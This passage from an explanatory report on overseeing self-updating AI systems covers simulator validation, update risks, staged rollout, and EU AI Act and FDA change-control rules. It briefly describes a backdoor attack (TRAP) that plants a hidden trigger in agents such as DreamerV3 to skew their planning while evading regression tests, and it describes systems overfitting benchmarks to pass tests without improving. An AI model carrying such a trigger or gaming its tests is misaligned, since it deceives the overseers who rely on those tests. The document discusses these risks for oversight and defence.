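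Engineers could help find the cause by recreating the scene in the stored version of the simulator and running the same driving software. If the simulated car also hits the cyclist, the simulator was good enough and the manufacturer failed to try that scene. If the simulated car stops in time, the simulator was probably wrong. A declared envelope would also show whether the manufacturer had relied on the simulator in conditions its supplier had excluded. London expects authorities to examine the whole chain of evidence after an accident, but Oefinger and colleagues warn that separating a simulator's faults from an agent's requires data on real failures, which is scarce.

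It is also unclear how much the public should be told. The EU's simulation handbook goes to the authority, so a passenger or a rival researcher may never see it. A short public summary could give the simulator's envelope, how long its rollouts stay reliable, how closely it agrees with real tests, and how much its training data overlaps with the agent's. None of this would reveal how the software works. But companies have a legitimate reason to keep some details private, since someone could manipulate a world model to make an unsafe agent look safe.

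The new UN rules will probably make it more pressing to settle who may test the simulator. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the European Commission proposed an explanation of the draft that would let assessors run their confirmatory tests virtually, provided the tests stay within the scope of the simulation tools. If an assessor uses the manufacturer's own simulator, the confirmatory tests will repeat any errors the simulator introduced into the manufacturer's tests.

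Independent researchers have even less access. Oefinger and colleagues could examine Vista and Epona because anyone can download and run both models, but most commercial simulators are not open in this way. An authority could still test a simulator without access to its model. It could keep a private collection of real crashes and near misses, give the manufacturer only the first few seconds of each and the car's actions, and compare the simulator's forecasts with what happened.

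## Oversight of models that change after release

Regulators and customers approve a particular version of a system, but an evolver keeps changing its world model afterwards. If it adopts an update every week, the model in use at the end of the year will be about 50 versions newer than the one that was safety-tested in January. Fully assessing each version would often take longer than that version stays in use. Overseers therefore have to judge the process that produces the updates as well as the original model.

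### How an update can make a model worse

According to Chu and colleagues, the bottleneck for an evolver is usually checking fixes safely rather than generating them. They describe the risks of benchmark overfitting, knowledge contamination and misattribution cascades.

Benchmark overfitting occurs when the tests for new versions resemble the training data too closely, so the system learns to pass them without getting better at its job. Picking the best-scoring of many updates can also make a system look better than it is. Suppose a robot's true success rate is 80%, and 20 updates are tried that make no real difference. If each update gets its own 100 test lifts, the best will score about 87% by luck. Even if every update lowered the true rate to 78%, the best would score about 86%, which is still above the robot's original rate.

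Knowledge contamination occurs when the system learns from biased or deliberately planted evidence. The damage may show only in unusual situations. Chu and colleagues mention an attack called TRAP, which plants a hidden trigger in agents such as DreamerV3. The trigger changes how the agent ranks a few imagined futures, and so which plan it picks. Without the trigger, the agent behaves normally, so ordinary regression tests would probably miss the attack. Contamination can also be accidental, as when an autonomous laboratory misreads an X-ray pattern and records a false reaction.

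In a misattribution cascade, a fix for one fault makes something else worse. Suppose a robot drops 10% of smooth cups and crushes 1% of paper ones. It lowers its friction estimate for all cups, so its planner sets a tighter grip. It now drops only 2% of smooth cups but crushes 5% of paper ones. If 70% of the cups are paper, total losses rise from 3.7% to 4.1%.

### Stability, speed and a traceable record

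A developer wants an evolver to keep its old abilities, learn quickly, and leave a record that links every change to the evidence behind it. Chu and colleagues call this a trilemma of stability, plasticity and auditability, and they know of no current system that achieves all three.

More regression tests protect old abilities but delay each fix. If the full test set requires 2,000 real lifts and a robot can do 500 a day, testing delays every update by four days. Retraining on thousands of records at once is faster, but it is hard to tell which records introduced an error. Adding one written rule at a time leaves a clear record, but rules cannot express everything a network can learn.

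Developers can avoid part of the conflict by treating temporary and lasting changes differently. A robot can tighten its grip after a slip and undo the adjustment when the task ends. This needs little extra testing if the force has a fixed limit. A lasting change to the model justifies a slower procedure because it affects every later task.

### An update, step by step

For a fleet of robots that keep dropping smooth cups, a careful update could go as follows:

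1. **Log the evidence.** The robots record what the model predicted, what they did and what happened, in enough detail for someone to replay each failure.
2. **Diagnose the fault.** The system first rules out causes outside the model, such as a worn gripper pad.
3. **Prepare a candidate change.** The system retrains a copy and leaves the working model alone. If the candidate combines several changes, the system also tests versions that leave one out, to find what each contributes.
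4. **Run the regression tests.** The candidate has to handle the smooth cups and everything the old model handled well, including paper cups.
5. **Run a fresh held-out test.** Someone outside the update process chooses new cups and rooms. These tests need regular replacement, because the system can gradually adapt to any test whose results it receives.
6. **Release the update to a few robots.** The rest of the fleet keeps the old model while engineers compare the two groups.
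7. **Roll back if necessary.** The developer restores the old version and keeps the records of what went wrong.

A limited release is good at catching frequent failures. If an update raises the drop rate from 1% to 3%, ten robots that each make 100 lifts a day will drop about 30 cups on the first day instead of the usual ten. But a failure that happens once in 100,000 lifts will take 100 days, on average, to appear.

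Rolling back a faulty world model may not be enough. If a policy was trained inside it, the developer also has to restore the old policy and discard any training data the model generated.

Even strict tests will let some harmful updates through. Suppose each harmful update has a 5% chance of passing them all. If the system proposes 20 harmful updates and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

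$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

If the system proposes one update a night and one in ten is harmful, it will propose twenty harmful updates in about seven months.

A second test that also misses 5% would lower the chance from 64% to about 5% if its mistakes are unrelated to the first test's. If half the harmful updates that pass the first test also pass the second, the chance is still about 40%. The held-out test should therefore come from someone else and use different situations.

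The 20 results may not be independent either. If all the harmful updates share one flaw, the tests may catch all of them or none. There is then only a 5% chance that any harmful update passes, but if one does, all 20 do.

### What the EU's AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act allows for systems that keep learning. The European Commission's *Article 3* page includes "adaptiveness after deployment" in the definition of an AI system. High-risk systems need a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the Act's requirements, before they go on sale, and another after any "substantial modification".

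*Article 3*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines a change as substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. An unexpected update can therefore be lawful without a new assessment if compliance is unaffected, but the provider may have to repeat much of the testing to find out.

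According to the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, automatic changes to a learning system's algorithm and performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them. Article 43 makes this exemption binding and requires the provider to describe the changes in its technical documentation. A provider could probably use the exemption for a friction estimate that is allowed to vary between 0.2 and 0.8. A promise to adopt whatever passes the tests seems too open-ended, because the provider must determine the changes themselves in advance, not just the method for choosing them.

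Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Suppose a lender's model wrongly predicts that people in one district will not repay. The lender stops offering loans there, so it never gets the repayments that would correct the model. An evolver could break the loop by offering a few loans there at random, if it has permission to experiment.

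These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

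If a type of high-risk system was lawfully on the market before the relevant date, companies may keep selling it without meeting the new requirements until its design changes significantly. It is unclear whether automatic learning counts as such a change. A system from before that date may also have no conformity assessment in which its provider could have listed planned changes.

Factory robots will mostly come under different rules. The European Union has limited how far the AI Act applies directly to machinery and told the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the separate machinery regulation. These must apply by August 2, 2028, and will include the requirement on feedback loops. The exemption for planned changes will not be carried over, so approval of a robot's updates will depend on the machinery regulation's own rules about modifications.

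A change of purpose can be hard to recognise in an agent. The Brussels think tank CERRE warns in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) that an agent's intended purpose and risk class can be difficult to determine. A kitchen robot that learns to sort a resident's pills may have acquired a new purpose without anyone choosing it. If another company changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk, that company takes on the provider's duties. When the system changes itself, responsibility presumably stays with the provider that built in the ability to learn.

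### Approving a range of changes in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers seek approval for future changes along with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) applies this to devices that contain AI. A plan has to describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

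An insulin pump that predicts how a dose will affect blood sugar shows what a plan might include. In the December 2024 text of the guidance, the FDA gives three types of change that may be suitable:

- better performance after retraining on new data of the same kind, such as blood sugar readings from more patients
- new sources of input, such as a sensor from another manufacturer, and limited additions such as the patient's age
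- use in a specific group within the population for which the device already has approval

The FDA will consider both automatic and manual updates, and it suggests fixed boundaries for the automatic ones. A plan may also let devices change differently in different places, so each pump could adapt to its own patient. The manufacturer has to explain which local conditions would justify a change and how often updates will happen.

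These plans address some of the risks that Chu and colleagues describe. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), a compliant plan states what triggers retraining, which parts of the model may change and how the manufacturer will control overfitting. It also uses test data from several sites, kept separate from the training data.

If a manufacturer departs from its plan, for example by releasing an update that failed the agreed performance test, the FDA may seize the device or seek a court order. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new application.

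The table compares how the European and American rules would probably treat different revisions to the pump's model.

| Revision | EU exemption for planned changes | FDA change control plan |
|---|---|---|
| New parameter values | Yes, within limits that the provider set and the assessment covered | Yes, within the plan's limits |
| A different make of sensor | Possible, if the provider planned for it | Yes, if it supplies the same type of signal |
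| A new component, such as a separate network for exercise | Only if the provider specified and tested it in advance | Not among the FDA's examples, but possible if specific and testable |
| A new hypothesis, such as an unknown effect of fever on insulin | No realistic way to specify it | No realistic way to specify it |
| A new intended purpose | No | No |

New components are difficult to approve in advance because Recital 128 lists a change of software architecture as an example of a change that may require a new assessment. New hypotheses are harder still, because a provider can describe a new value for a known variable in advance, but not a variable that nobody has thought of. Advance approval is therefore least able to cover the kind of revision that Chu and colleagues consider the most advanced. The system can still propose a new hypothesis, but people would have to assess it before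 the device uses it.

Small approved changes can also add up. If each version may differ from the last in 2% of its decisions, the twentieth may differ from the approved one in as many as 40%. A regulator can limit this drift by comparing each version with the last one it assessed. Similarly, when a manufacturer seeks clearance by comparing a new device with an older one, the FDA uses the older device as it was before any changes under that device's plan.

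That comparison requires a measure of change. For general-purpose AI models, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre describes two approaches: comparing the modified model's abilities or individual answers with the original's, or estimating the change indirectly from the modification process. For a world model, comparing forecasts and decisions seems safer than relying on indirect measures, because changing a single friction value can alter thousands of forecasts.

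### Experiments on people and in laboratories

An evolver may choose an action to learn from it, even when another action has a better expected result. Suppose a tutoring program has one explanation that works for 80% of pupils and another whose estimated success rate is uncertain but is actually 50%. Trying the second on 100 pupils would improve that estimate, but about 30 more of them would fail to understand the lesson than with the first.

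People can consent to an evolver's experiments only if they know roughly what it might try. In an ordinary study, researchers describe the experiment beforehand, but an evolver chooses its next experiment after analysing the last. The developer of a tutoring program could ask for consent to a defined range of experiments, such as trying different explanations of fractions, and exclude others, such as giving pupils false feedback about their ability. This does not work for bystanders, such as a pedestrian who has not agreed to help a car learn how people react to late braking.

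Articles 60 and 61 of the AI Act normally require companies to get participants' informed consent before they test unreleased high-risk systems in real-world conditions. Participants can withdraw, and companies must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. In 2026, the European Union extended this type of testing to more regulated products. But an evolver also experiments after release, and the Act's consent requirement does not appear to cover those experiments. Data protection, medical and consumer law may still apply.

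In laboratory work, the most informative experiments are often those where the model is least able to predict danger. Suppose a model predicts that a reaction will peak at 180°C in a vessel that is safe up to 250°C. For familiar recipes, its typical error (one standard deviation) is 10°C, so overheating is extremely unlikely. For an unfamiliar recipe, the error might be 40°C, which implies about a 4% chance of exceeding the limit if the errors follow a bell curve.

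A safety limit should therefore not depend on the model the system is trying to correct. Chu and colleagues recommend keeping the rules a system must obey separate from what it learns. In a laboratory, an independent temperature switch can stop the heater whatever the model predicts. Dropping human-set limits on recipes, as SPACESHIP does, can be reasonable, but limits that protect people and equipment need to stay.

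Keeping evidence for audits conflicts with privacy, because replaying a failure may require video from someone's kitchen. Chu and colleagues suggest keeping cleaned logs and hashes (short codes computed from the data), and either storing more sensitive material only temporarily or restricting access to it. But a hash can sometimes reveal the original data. If it was computed from a four-digit door code, anyone who knows the method can hash all 10,000 possible codes and see which one matches.

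EU data protection law still applies to this evidence. The EU also allows developers to use sensitive personal data, such as health records, to find and correct bias, but they must delete the data once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. An auditor may then be unable to repeat the original analysis. A developer could sometimes keep a reconstructed test instead, such as one that uses the cup's shape, weight and grip force without the video. Deleting the recordings does not remove what the model has learned from them.

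The AI Act's research exemptions cover some of these experiments. Article 2 excludes systems that developers build and use solely for scientific research. This probably includes many autonomous laboratories, though other safety laws still apply to them. Article 2 also excludes research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions, so a developer that lets an unfinished agent negotiate with real customers cannot rely on this second exclusion.

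The exemption is harder to apply when an agent unexpectedly leaves a closed test and changes a stranger's database. The Act defines real-world testing partly by the purpose of the test, so a developer who intended a laboratory test could argue that the accident was still exempt research. That reading would leave the stranger with less protection than a volunteer in a planned trial. It would make more sense for the exemption to end when the effects reach people or systems outside the developer's control.

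### Strict approval and the cost of waiting

The case for strict approval is that developers cannot quickly measure how an update affects rare accidents. For example, a driverless fleet that changes its software every week will never drive 275 million miles on one version. Automatic updates can also spread the same mistake to every machine at once, while independent repairs would tend to fail in different ways. Developers have commercial reasons to judge their own updates generously, so an outside check is useful even when their tests are good.

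A model that stays the same can also become less safe as its surroundings change. ECMWF's learned weather model, for example, lost accuracy when its starting data changed. Chu and colleagues list similar changes elsewhere, including new website layouts and recalibrated instruments. Developers may also discover that a model was wrong from the start. The EU's grace period could then discourage them from fixing it, because a significant design change would make the full requirements apply.

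Suppose a known fault in a fleet causes ten accidents a month. A proposed fix has a 90% chance of lowering this to two and a 10% chance of raising it to 100. Approval would take six months. Assume one month of use is enough to recognise and remove a bad update.

| Choice | Average accidents over six months | Accidents in the first month if the fix is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for approval | 60 | 10 |
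| Update the whole fleet now | About 26 | 100 |
| Update 5% of the fleet for a month, then decide | About 24 | About 15 |

In this example, waiting is the worst choice on average, and a limited release avoids most of the danger of a bad fix. This result depends heavily on whether developers can recognise a bad fix within a month. If the update prevents frequent minor accidents but makes a rare fatal one more likely, a month's data may look excellent.

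Even under strict approval rules, the operator can stop using a model's faulty function while a fix awaits approval, for example by having the robots leave smooth cups to people. The FDA explains a related principle in its slides about change control plans, which is that a device must remain safe and effective without any of the planned changes. A manufacturer therefore cannot release an unsafe pump on the promise that later changes will make it safe.

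Withdrawing a system can harm people who depend on it. A patient may have no other insulin pump, and a hospital may not have enough staff to do its robots' work. Regulators could let developers immediately release updates that only restrict what a system does, and require approval before they restore or extend a function. Restrictions can also be dangerous, since a car whose driving function is suddenly disabled may stop in a motorway lane, so developers would need to test the safe fallback before the original release.
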